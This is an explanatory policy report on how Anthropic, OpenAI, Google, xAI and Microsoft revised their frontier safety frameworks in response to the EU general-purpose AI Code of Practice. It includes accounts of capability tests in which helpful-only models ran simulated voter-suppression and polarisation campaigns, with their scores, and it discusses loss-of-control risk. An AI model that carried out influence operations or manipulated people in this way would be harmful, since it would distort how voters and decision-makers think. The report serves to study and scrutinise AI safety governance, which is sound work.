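# How AI developers changed their safety frameworks to meet the EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice

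## What the Code requires and who signed it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other firms build into their own products. The European Commission, the European Union's executive arm, published it on 10 July 2025 to help those companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern every provider of such models. Its third chapter, on safety and security, concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. From here on, "the Code" usually means that chapter.

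A company that signs the chapter promises to write down how it assesses and reduces the most serious risks from its models, and to give that document to the regulator. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already written safety policies voluntarily, and after signing they revised them or wrote new ones. Judging how significant those changes are, and how much the Code influenced them, first requires knowing what the Code requires.

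According to the European Commission's Q&A on the Code, thirteen independent experts, not Commission officials, led the drafting. The process began in July 2024 and drew more than 1,400 participants and over 1,600 written submissions. Nine of the experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, were responsible for the safety chapter. AI companies also commented on the drafts, so the firms that later signed the Code had some input into the text.

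### Which models the law covers

The binding rules are in the AI Act itself. Article 55 places four duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models can cause.

A model can enter this class in two ways under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026. It qualifies if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to that standard.

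In practice, the test depends mostly on how much computation went into training the model. The law presumes high-impact capabilities once that computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion arithmetic steps. The threshold for counting as a general-purpose model is a hundred times lower, at 10^23, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Recital 112 of the Act, in the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy, gives a company two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the higher threshold or after it becomes known that the model will. A company can challenge the presumption by arguing from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*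 (2025).

The nine experts who drafted the chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online copy of the full text by one of the vice-chairs. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of covered models. They also warned that a fixed computing threshold would become outdated, since estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. The Commission has put the threshold under review, but the consolidated text of July 2026 still sets it at 10^25.

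Article 55 imposes four duties. A provider must evaluate its model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", whether they come from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. And it must keep the model and the hardware it runs on adequately secure against cyberattack. The Code adds a list of specific risks, an account of what makes a risk acceptable, and a requirement to write a safety framework, none of which are in Article 55.

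### Ten commitments

Signatories of the safety and security chapter commit to:

1. adopt a Safety and Security Framework, the document that describes how the company manages systemic risk;
2. identify the systemic risks that each model poses, including four that the Code names;
3. analyse each of those risks, by testing the model and by other means;
4. decide by stated criteria whether the risks are acceptable, and proceed only if they are;
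5. put safety mitigations in place, such as filters on what goes into and comes out of the model;
6. protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and unauthorised access;
7. send the AI Office a Model Report on each model's risks and safeguards;
8. assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company;
9. track and report serious incidents;
10. keep records, and publish summaries of the Framework and the Model Reports where necessary.

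Commitments 2 to 5 spell out the duties to evaluate models and mitigate risks, while 6 and 9 correspond to the duties on cybersecurity and incidents. The other four, which concern documents and management, have no direct counterpart among Article 55's duties. They matter a good deal for what companies later published, because Commitment 1 turns a policy that some developers had adopted by choice into a document the regulator expects to receive.

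The Framework must explain when in a model's life the company will run extra tests, which levels of capability or risk would call for stronger safeguards, and roughly what those safeguards would be. It must also estimate when a model will pass the highest level that any of the company's existing models has reached. If governments or other outsiders can influence a decision to release a model, the Framework must describe how.

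A company must approve its Framework internally no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of a covered model, and at least two weeks before that model goes on the market. It must then reassess the Framework at least every twelve months, or earlier if it has grounds to think it is no longer adequate. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. When companies publish their changelogs, these are some of the better evidence about their motives, though they are still the companies' own accounts.

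CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter in July 2025 as the clearest articulation so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. That may well be right, though much of the text depends on the word "appropriate", which the glossary defines only broadly, as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The glossary ties "best practice" to what providers of these models accept among themselves as the best available methods, and defines "state of the art" as whatever goes beyond that. The industry therefore partly sets the standard, which changes as industry practice changes.

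### What a signature does in law

Under *Article 55* of the AI Act, providers may rely on codes of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a European harmonised standard is published. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. Complying with them gives providers a "presumption of conformity" with the Act, a stronger status that people often mistakenly attribute to the Code. The European Commission's *Article 53* text has the same two-part rule for the duties that apply to all general-purpose models. The Code's statement of objectives also says that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

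When a company is presumed to have complied, the regulator has to show otherwise. A signatory to the Code still has to make its own case, and although the Code gives it an accepted way to do so, the AI Office may find the case insufficient.

The Code also imposes no new obligations, according to the European Commission, but signing it changes how the Commission supervises a company. The Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) says that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. A provider that has not signed must report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for example through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were expected to get smaller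 fines as well as lighter scrutiny.

A signatory can withdraw at any time, and if the Code changes, each company decides again whether to sign the new version. A company that withdraws must still comply with Article 55 and loses only the easier way to show that it does.

### What outsiders can check

The Framework a company gives the AI Office can differ from the document on its website. Under Measure 1.4 of the Code, signatories give the AI Office unredacted access to their Framework, and to every update, within five business days of approving it. The Office also receives the Model Reports, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The AI Act requires the Office to keep all this material confidential.

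The rule for public disclosure is much looser. Measure 10.2 requires a company to publish a summarised version of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The company may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards if known. The measure does not specify who decides what is necessary, so the company initially makes that decision.

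The Code also exempts a company from publishing a summary of its Framework if all its models are "similarly safe or safer" models. Such a model scores no higher than an earlier reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and the company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause harm. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared, or have passed a full risk assessment since. A frontier developer's next model is normally more capable than its last, so this exemption will seldom cover all its models, and the vaguer condition of necessity matters more.

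This limits what anyone outside the AI Office can establish. A company that publishes nothing may still have filed a complete Framework. A published document may be the Framework itself or a summary of it. If it is a summary, a difference between two versions may reflect a change in what the company discloses rather than in its underlying rules. Comparing public texts is still worthwhile because they are most of the available evidence.

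### Who signed, and when the rules took effect

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code. Those that matter most for safety frameworks are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the rest are smaller or more specialised firms. The drafters estimated that the safety chapter would cover 5 to 15 providers, and if that was roughly right, a good number of these firms have no model to which it applies. Companies without such a model may sign the chapter anyway.

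xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the safety and security chapter and nothing else. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright, but for present purposes it is a signatory like the others.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code's "over-reach" would throttle the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe (quoted in Chatham House, *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics*, 2025). Kent Walker of Google committed his company to signing but said that the rules risked slowing AI in Europe. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta had still not signed a year later, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Article 55 still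 applies to any Meta model with systemic risk, so the company is a useful comparison for judging what the Code itself achieved.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 1 August 2025 | News reports that the Commission has confirmed the Code as an adequate compliance tool and named the first signatories |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of Article 55 begin to apply to newly released models |
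| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to investigate and fine providers begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |

For the year between the second and third August dates, the duties applied but the Commission could not yet punish anyone for neglecting them. It also promised to treat signatories that had not carried out every commitment straight away as acting in good faith. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission, 2026) describes using the time for "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and reports that most of the relevant companies had signed and were implementing the Code. Any framework that a company published that year was therefore a response to a legal duty that the Commission could not yet enforce with penalties.

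The EU has since amended the AI Act and postponed its main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into certain regulated products. WSGR, a law firm, confirmed in August 2026 that the amendment did not change when enforcement starts for general-purpose models. The three models that the drafters named as examples were all on the market before August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027, the last date in the table, to make them comply.

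### The policies that came before

Companies had been writing safety frameworks for nearly two years when the Code appeared. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Also in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish similar frameworks. In the best-known frameworks, the company describes a level of dangerous capability, tests whether a model has reached it, and commits to having stronger safeguards in place if it has. These frameworks were voluntary. Each company chose its own thresholds and could rewrite them, and no regulator checked whether it kept to them. The Code's drafters therefore had existing policies to build on, and the Code overlapped considerably with them. *Mapping Industry Practices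 to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the measures in the Code's third draft with what leading companies had already adopted voluntarily.

### Three tests of a change

Because of that history, a passage in a new framework that matches the Code is not by itself evidence that the Code changed anything. Three questions help to determine whether it did.

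A company has tightened its safety framework if the published text now requires more of the company than the text it replaced or supplemented. A company that only names a new risk has tightened its framework less than one that also states at what point it would add safeguards or hold a model back.

A company can write the Code's requirements into its voluntary policy, or it can leave that policy alone and write a separate compliance document to meet its legal duties. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework are separate compliance documents. Because Article 55 is about risks at Union level, a document written strictly for compliance might cover only the models that a company offers in the EU. The older policy would then still govern the company's conduct elsewhere and its handling of unreleased models.

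Whether practice changed is the hardest of the three questions to answer from outside, because the documents most likely to settle it are the Model Reports and incident reports that companies send to the AI Office in confidence. A company can adopt stricter wording and go on testing and releasing models as before. New wording may also only describe what its staff were already doing. Better evidence than a change in wording would be, for example, an outside evaluation of a kind the company had not previously allowed, or a release it delayed because a risk failed the stated criteria.

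## What each signatory published in response

By September 2026, five of the main signatories had published a new or revised safety framework since the Code appeared. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate compliance document and kept their voluntary policies. Google, xAI and Microsoft revised their existing frameworks. Amazon and Cohere, a smaller developer that also signed, had not changed theirs since February 2025. Mistral AI had not published a safety framework.

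Zhu (2026) assembled the most complete collection of these documents at the Oxford Internet Institute for *Silent Revision*. The collection contains the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks up to September 2026 and each company's own account of its changes. Zhu then compared successive versions one commitment at a time. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how firmly it binds, what the company discloses or what follows from a test result. Language models did much of this coding and Zhu settled the disputed cases, but no second person coded the texts independently. The counts below therefore show the direction of a revision more reliably than its exact size.

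### Separate compliance documents

When Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign the Code, it wrote that the Code's mandatory Safety and Security Frameworks "build upon" its Responsible Scaling Policy. However, it did not change that policy for the rest of the year. On 19 December, thirteen days before California's SB 53 took effect, it published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

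The announcement, Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), is almost entirely about SB 53. In it, Anthropic says the new document is meant to comply with that law "and other regulatory requirements", but never names the Code or the AI Act. In July 2026, Anthropic used the same phrase to describe the framework on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices, again without mentioning the Code.

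Anthropic very probably wrote the compliance framework for both California and the EU, although it announced it only for California. In the changelog's March 2026 entry, which Zhu reproduces, Anthropic refers to "risk tiers" across "all four systemic risk categories". These terms match the Code, which requires signatories to define "systemic risk tiers" and names four risks that every signatory must consider, whereas SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk". Blockchain News, in a report on the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, also listed the Code among the requirements that Anthropic addresses through the framework, along with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

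California's SB 53 may explain why a company would publish a framework that mentions only California. The law obliges large developers to "clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on their website, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR. The Code's rule on publication is much looser, so a company with duties under both has to publish something for California in any case. A public document that mentions only California is therefore weak evidence that the company ignored the Code when writing it.

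Anthropic has issued four versions of the compliance framework:

- version 1, on 19 December 2025;
- version 1.1, on 2 March 2026, which revised the tiers and added provisional ones for harmful manipulation;
- version 1.2, on 8 June 2026, which changed thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical or biological weapons;
- version 2, on 24 July 2026, which changed the threshold for automated research again.

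Most of these changes began in the voluntary policy. According to its version history, Anthropic revised the weapons threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy on 26 May 2026. It revised the compliance framework thirteen days later, giving the same explanation in nearly the same words. The July change came sixteen days after version 3.4 of the policy, and Anthropic explains in its changelog that it was aligning the framework with that version. The tiers for harmful manipulation are an exception, since the voluntary policy has no threshold for that risk. Otherwise, Anthropic seems to have kept deciding most of its rules in the voluntary policy and then restating them in the framework it publishes to comply with the law.

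Outsiders cannot fully check this because, as Zhu found, Anthropic had withdrawn the first three texts from the portal that hosts the framework. The changelog is the only public guide to what they contained.

Anthropic meanwhile rewrote its voluntary policy. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and four smaller updates followed by July. The first section of the latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives recommendations for the whole industry, and later sections cover the company's safety roadmap, periodic risk reports, and governance. In its published notes on the versions up to 3.3, Anthropic attributes the changes to experience and changing threat models and does not mention the Code.

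Zhu counted 56 commitments that version 3.0 weakened, removed or moved elsewhere, compared with only four that it strengthened and 26 that it added. Anthropic openly explained the most important loosening, the end of its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind, but it was less open about some others. Version 2.2 had committed the company to plan audits of its security programme, including independent testing by expert red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Version 3.0 omits that commitment, and the compliance framework contains a more general statement about independent review of security controls. Because Anthropic's account of the rewrite does not connect the two, anyone who reads only the voluntary policy would conclude that the commitment had disappeared, and the compliance framework alone does not show that the commitment was once more specific.

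OpenAI responded later and much more explicitly. It published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, almost ten months after the duties of Article 55 began to apply to new models. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) names both SB 53 and the Code. The *Frontier Governance Framework* identifies itself as both the "Frontier AI Framework" that California's SB 53 requires and, for the EU, the "publicly available summary" of OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework.

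The word "summary" implies that OpenAI has a fuller text that the public has not seen. The Code's deadlines for approving a Framework and sending it to the AI Office apply to that fuller text. OpenAI may have filed it long before May 2026, so the public document's date is weak evidence of when the company began to comply.

The public version's layout closely follows the Code. Its sections on systemic risk cover identification, analysis, "acceptance determination" and safety mitigations, in the same order as the Code's second to fifth commitments. Further sections cover security, model reports, responsibility within the company and changes to the framework. OpenAI cites an appendix of the Code by number to explain when it will not update a Model Report. To use one text for two laws, OpenAI defines "systemic" risks as both the catastrophic risks of SB 53 and the systemic risks of the AI Act.

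OpenAI says the document explains how it meets its legal duties and records its "current" processes. Anthropic wrote in December that much of its compliance framework evolved from practices it had followed for years. Neither company presents its compliance document as a change in what it does. That may be modesty or caution, since a company that announced a large change would be admitting that it had previously fallen short of what the law now requires. Even so, these descriptions are a reason not to assume that new text in the documents reflects a change in practice.

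OpenAI's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, remains in place. OpenAI calls it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and says that the governance framework applies the relevant parts of it to specific legal obligations. It adds in the governance framework that the two documents overlap and together describe its practices. The Preparedness Framework may use different definitions of catastrophic risk, and it does not depend on the computing thresholds in the laws. As of September 2026, OpenAI had last revised the Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, three months before the Code appeared, so anything the Code led it to publish is in the governance framework.

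On 31 July 2026, just before the Commission's enforcement powers began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its work on safety, security and transparency matches the Code. The account covered transparency, which made it broader than the governance framework OpenAI published in May. Because the company was describing its own compliance, the account is weaker evidence than an independent assessment would be.

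### Revisions of an existing framework

Google continued to use a single document, its Frontier Safety Framework. It published version 3.0 on 22 September 2025, seven weeks after the duties in Article 55 took effect, and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026.

The newer version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cites neither the Code nor any law as a reason for the document. It says the framework draws on "the broader conversation" about such documents, and a footnote lists examples from the British government, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and an industry body. The only reference to legislation is a link in that footnote to Anthropic's announcement about SB 53.

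Some of the wording nonetheless resembles that of European law. Google describes the framework as addressing risks from "high-impact capabilities", the criterion for whether a model falls under Article 55. It refers to "Frontier AI Safety and Security Frameworks", which is close to the Code's own name for the document. It also promises to review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe the framework is no longer adequate, as the Code requires. As a signatory, Google must have a Safety and Security Framework, but it does not say whether this document is that Framework, a summary of it or something else.

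Google lists six changes in version 3.1 of its framework. It added a lower capability level to track for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, merged its treatment of misaligned models with that of models that speed up AI research, and raised its recommended security level for three kinds of dangerous capability. It also gave a fuller account of how it manages risk, described its internal governance and added a glossary. Google gives a reason only for the higher security level, which is meant to protect against insiders and attackers not backed by a state. Since the Code also calls for reasons, the changelog sent to the AI Office should contain more than this list.

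Between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google's framework, Zhu counted 17 commitments that became weaker or disappeared, seven that became stronger and eight that were new. Version 3.1 strengthened ten, weakened six and added eleven. It is one of the few revisions in the collection in which strengthening outweighed weakening, and it came out less than four months before the Commission could start imposing fines. With only two Google revisions to compare, the timing could easily be a coincidence.

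xAI has changed its framework more often than Google and explained it less. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) dates the company's decision to sign to 31 July 2025. Three weeks later, on 20 August, xAI published its Risk Management Framework, which had existed until then only as a draft from February. Two days after that it replaced the file without changing the date. The only difference was that "AISI", the usual abbreviation for an AI safety institute, had gone from a list of organisations that helped to choose topics for a filter against biological weapons.

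On 30 December 2025, xAI published a successor called the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, a name similar to the term in SB 53. xAI (2025) states that the document complies with the Californian law and that the risks it discusses include catastrophic risk as that law defines it. Little else changed. Zhu found nine material changes from the August text: five additions, three strengthened commitments and one weakened commitment.

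The next revision was much larger. This version, which is the current one, took effect on 30 June 2026, about five weeks before the Commission's powers began (xAI, 2026). By Zhu's count, it weakened or removed 24 commitments, strengthened ten and added ten. xAI replaced a numerical limit on how often a model may be dishonest in one test with a promise to apply "systemic risk acceptance criteria" to each risk it identifies and to judge whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable. The new passage resembles the Code's fourth commitment so closely that xAI almost certainly drafted it with the Code in mind. Zhu classed the change as a weakening.

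xAI has never published an account of any of its revisions. It may well have given the AI Office the changelogs that the Code requires, but the public can only infer the company's reasons from the wording and the dates.

Microsoft revised its framework once, in February 2026, a year after the first version. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's, Microsoft says it wants to identify highly capable models before risks emerge, and leaves less capable ones to its broader AI governance programme. It expects to revise the text significantly over time.

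Microsoft's changelog contains the plainest admission by any of these companies that regulation changed a particular commitment, and the change weakened it. Microsoft had voluntarily promised to discuss every six months how the framework might need to improve. It now promises to do so at least every twelve months, a change it says was made "to align with regulatory obligations". Microsoft does not specify the obligations in that entry. Twelve months is the longest interval the Code allows between reviews, and OpenAI's governance framework applies the same interval under both the Code and SB 53, so Microsoft could have meant either.

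Microsoft's changelog listed six items, while Zhu found 21 material changes in the revision. The company's account did not mention 13 of them even in general terms. Across the eight revisions in the collection that companies gave some account of, they did not mention 30 per cent of material changes even in general terms. For another 34 per cent, they named the type of commitment that had changed without saying what the change was or its direction. Statements of purpose in changelogs are useful evidence, but they cover well under half of what changed.

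Meta, which refused to sign the Code, also replaced its framework on 7 April 2026, so the revisions that year were not limited to signatories.

### Signatories with no new public framework

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework dates from 9 February 2025, and Cohere's Secure AI Frontier Model Framework from the same month. Both predate the final Code by about five months. Zhu found no later version of either as of September 2026.

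Mistral AI appears to have published no safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from December 2025, lists twelve developers with published frameworks, and Mistral is not among them. Nor is it in Zhu's collection from nine months later. The gap is more conspicuous than Cohere's because Mistral is Europe's best-known developer of large models and signed the whole Code.

The Code requires companies to publish little, so not publishing a new framework is not in itself a breach by these three. It does show that signing the Code was not enough to make them publish one. The signatories that did publish new texts also had other reasons to do so, either SB 53 or a habit of updating their policies.

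The table lists the latest known documents as of September 2026. Most of the dates come from Zhu.

| Company | Document | Date | Laws named | Stated relation to the voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | 19 December 2025; version 2 on 24 July 2026 | SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", in the announcement | Separate; the Responsible Scaling Policy remains the voluntary policy |
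| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, versions 3.0 to 3.4 | 24 February to 8 July 2026 | None in the notes on versions 3.0 to 3.3 | Is the voluntary policy |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | SB 53, the AI Act and the Code | Separate but overlapping; the Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, versions 3.0 and 3.1 | 22 September 2025; 17 April 2026 | None as a reason for version 3.1 | One document |
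| xAI | Risk Management Framework, later the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 20 August 2025; 30 December 2025; 30 June 2026 | SB 53 in the December version; the AI Act's term "systemic risk" in the June version | One document under two successive names |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 | Unspecified "regulatory obligations", in the changelog | One document |
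| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | 9 February 2025 | Older than the Code | No separate compliance document found |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | Older than the Code | No separate compliance document found |
| Mistral AI | None found | – | – | – |

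## Wider coverage of risks

The Code requires a signatory to assess each covered model for four categories of systemic risk, even if it thinks one of them is unimportant. The signatory must also follow a structured process to look for other systemic risks that the model poses. For each of the four categories and any other risk it identifies, Commitment 2 in Zacherl's copy of the text requires it to write scenarios of how the harm could come about.

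METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, restates the four compulsory categories:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (CBRN for short), where a model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons easier to design or acquire;
- cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
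- loss of control, which means "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model";
- harmful manipulation, where a model helps someone to distort strategically how large populations or high-stakes decision-makers think or act, whether by persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

Developers' voluntary policies already covered weapons and cyberattacks, and some developers had begun to address loss of control. Manipulation is the best test of the Code's influence, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had no threshold for it when the Code appeared.

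### The search for other risks

In METR's template, the open-ended route begins with the company listing possible harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It draws on outside research, on its monitoring of released models and on information from regulators. It then selects the risks that stem from the model's advanced capabilities and could do significant damage at scale. In the August 2025 version, METR's examples included risks to freedom of expression, economic security and the distribution of power.

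The companies' public documents reflect little of this breadth. OpenAI and Google each describe a broad search for risks and then name four areas, which closely match the four that the Code makes compulsory. Anthropic's compliance framework also names four areas.

Most of OpenAI's description of how it looks for risks predates the Code. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), the Preparedness Framework already relied on internal research and, where appropriate, on feedback from academics, independent experts, an industry body and the US government. OpenAI uses nearly the same list in its compliance document and adds the European Commission.

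Risks to fundamental rights are the most obvious omission. OpenAI illustrates severe harm with an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, figures that also appear in California's SB 53. The definition leaves room for other harms, but an election distorted by fake accounts might not reach either figure. Google limits its framework to severe risks from high-impact capabilities and leaves other risks to its wider AI principles. Anthropic says it studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity, but lists them separately from the risks its two frameworks cover.

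A company can follow the Code and still find only the four compulsory risks. The open-ended search for other risks is also supposed to be specific to each model, so any it finds may appear in the confidential Model Reports. Still, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks that December and found that most were close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The public versions that followed in 2026 give little reason to think this has changed much. Of the two requirements, only the compulsory list has had a visible effect on coverage so far.

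### How each company treats manipulation

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a separate risk. The company removed it in April 2025, before the Code appeared. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, after the removal OpenAI tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and also listed subjects for further research, including long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological risks.

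In May 2026, OpenAI brought the subject back in its compliance document, using the Code's term "harmful manipulation". The document defines this as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. The definition is a little narrower than the Code's because it does not mention high-stakes decision-makers, so a model that deceived one finance minister, for example, would fit it less well.

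OpenAI names manipulation as a risk but gives it only one short paragraph, whereas it sets out three risk tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. In that paragraph, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and warns that "this risk tier" may change substantially, although it never describes a tier for manipulation. It adds that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than evaluating the model beforehand.

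OpenAI also says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three categories, but is still in the early stages of developing an approach for manipulation. Its position on manipulation is hard to reconcile with Commitment 3 of the Code. For every identified risk, a signatory must gather outside information, evaluate the model, work out how the harm could arise, estimate the risk and monitor the model after release. OpenAI's public text describes only the monitoring for manipulation, though the fuller Framework it gives the AI Office may contain more.

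Google's written framework goes further. Version 3.0 added a manipulation threshold in September 2025, and version 3.1 kept it. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result.

If a model reached this threshold, Google would have to develop safeguards, test them and write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body would then have to approve the case before any external release. Google also recommends a level of security for the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. It considers more expensive protection unnecessary because, in its view, manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself.

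Google calls the threshold "exploratory" too. It describes research on severe manipulation as "nascent" and its own assessment as "subject to further research", and warns that it "may be substantially changed over time". OpenAI's paragraph, published six weeks after version 3.1, repeats the last two phrases word for word and refers to the subject's "nascency". OpenAI probably consulted Google's text when drafting it. This matters because the Code defines best practice by what providers accept among themselves. If every large developer calls its work on manipulation exploratory, the AI Office will find it harder to argue that industry practice requires more.

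Anthropic added harmful manipulation to its listed risks in stages. Its December 2025 announcement of its compliance framework listed cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It introduced provisional tiers for manipulation in March 2026. By July, the description on its Transparency Hub was nearly the same as the December sentence, but with "harmful manipulation" added to the list.

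xAI organised its 2025 framework around malicious use and loss of control. As a signatory it has to count manipulation among the systemic risks it identifies, so its June 2026 promise of acceptance criteria for each of them ought to cover manipulation too. But a promise to have criteria is a long way from a threshold, and it gives outsiders nothing to compare a model with.

### Whether the new category led to tests

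The best evidence of a change in practice on manipulation comes from Anthropic. In April 2026, the month after it added the provisional tiers, the company reported in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that it had tested for the first time whether models could plan and carry out influence operations on their own.

*Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the test. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety.) Anthropic gave each model the tools of a simulated social media platform, including moderators and accounts that pushed back. In one scenario, the model had to run a fake grassroots campaign to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. In the other, it had to find divisions in a society and inflame them with messages tailored to different groups. Anthropic used "helpful-only"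 versions of the models, which have had less training to refuse harmful requests, to measure what they could do rather than what they were willing to do. Each model's score is the average share of 70 success criteria it met.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |

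Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was more capable than its predecessors but would still need a person to direct most of the steps. It was poor at managing networks of false identities and coordinating the timing of messages. External evaluators agreed. The version with full safety training refused both scenarios from the start.

Anthropic likely designed this test at least partly for its compliance framework, given the test's timing and wording. The summary describes the test as measuring help to a malicious actor through "persuasion, deception, or personalized targeting", the same phrase, apart from spelling, as in METR's restatement of the Code. Anthropic's election work could also explain the test, since the company presented it as part of its preparations for the US midterms and had been testing its models for election misuse since 2024.

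The test has since become a regular part of Anthropic's system cards. Anthropic reported that, in an updated version of the test, the helpful-only Claude Opus 5 stayed well below what an autonomous operation would need. However, the later helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that the company associates with its "Tier 2 harmful manipulation threshold", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September.

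Anthropic classed this result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (too easy to measure the strongest models properly) and its targets were simulated rather than human. Both criticisms are fair, but the targets were also simulated when earlier models scored lower, and Anthropic drew conclusions from those results. If a low score counts as reassuring and a high one as inconclusive, the test cannot show that a model has reached the tier. Anthropic attaches no extra safeguard to the result in the card's summary.

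OpenAI describes a more cautious rule in its compliance document. It says that when it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has treated the model as having done so, even without direct evidence. But OpenAI has no tier for manipulation, so it cannot apply the rule to that risk.

Anthropic previously had no manipulation threshold. It now has a provisional one, a recurring test and a published result close to that threshold. This goes further than OpenAI's public framework, but there is no sign that a high score would change what Anthropic does.

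### Testing the model or watching its use

There is a serious argument for OpenAI's preference for monitoring. A persuasive political message is not dangerous in itself, and a legitimate campaign might publish the same one. Influence operations are harmful largely because of their fake accounts, volume and coordination, which a developer sees only once people are using the model. Anthropic's election tests illustrate the difficulty. They pair 300 harmful requests with 300 legitimate ones, some of them for campaign material, because a model that refused all political writing would be safe but not very useful. Persuasion is also hard to measure without human participants, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5.1.

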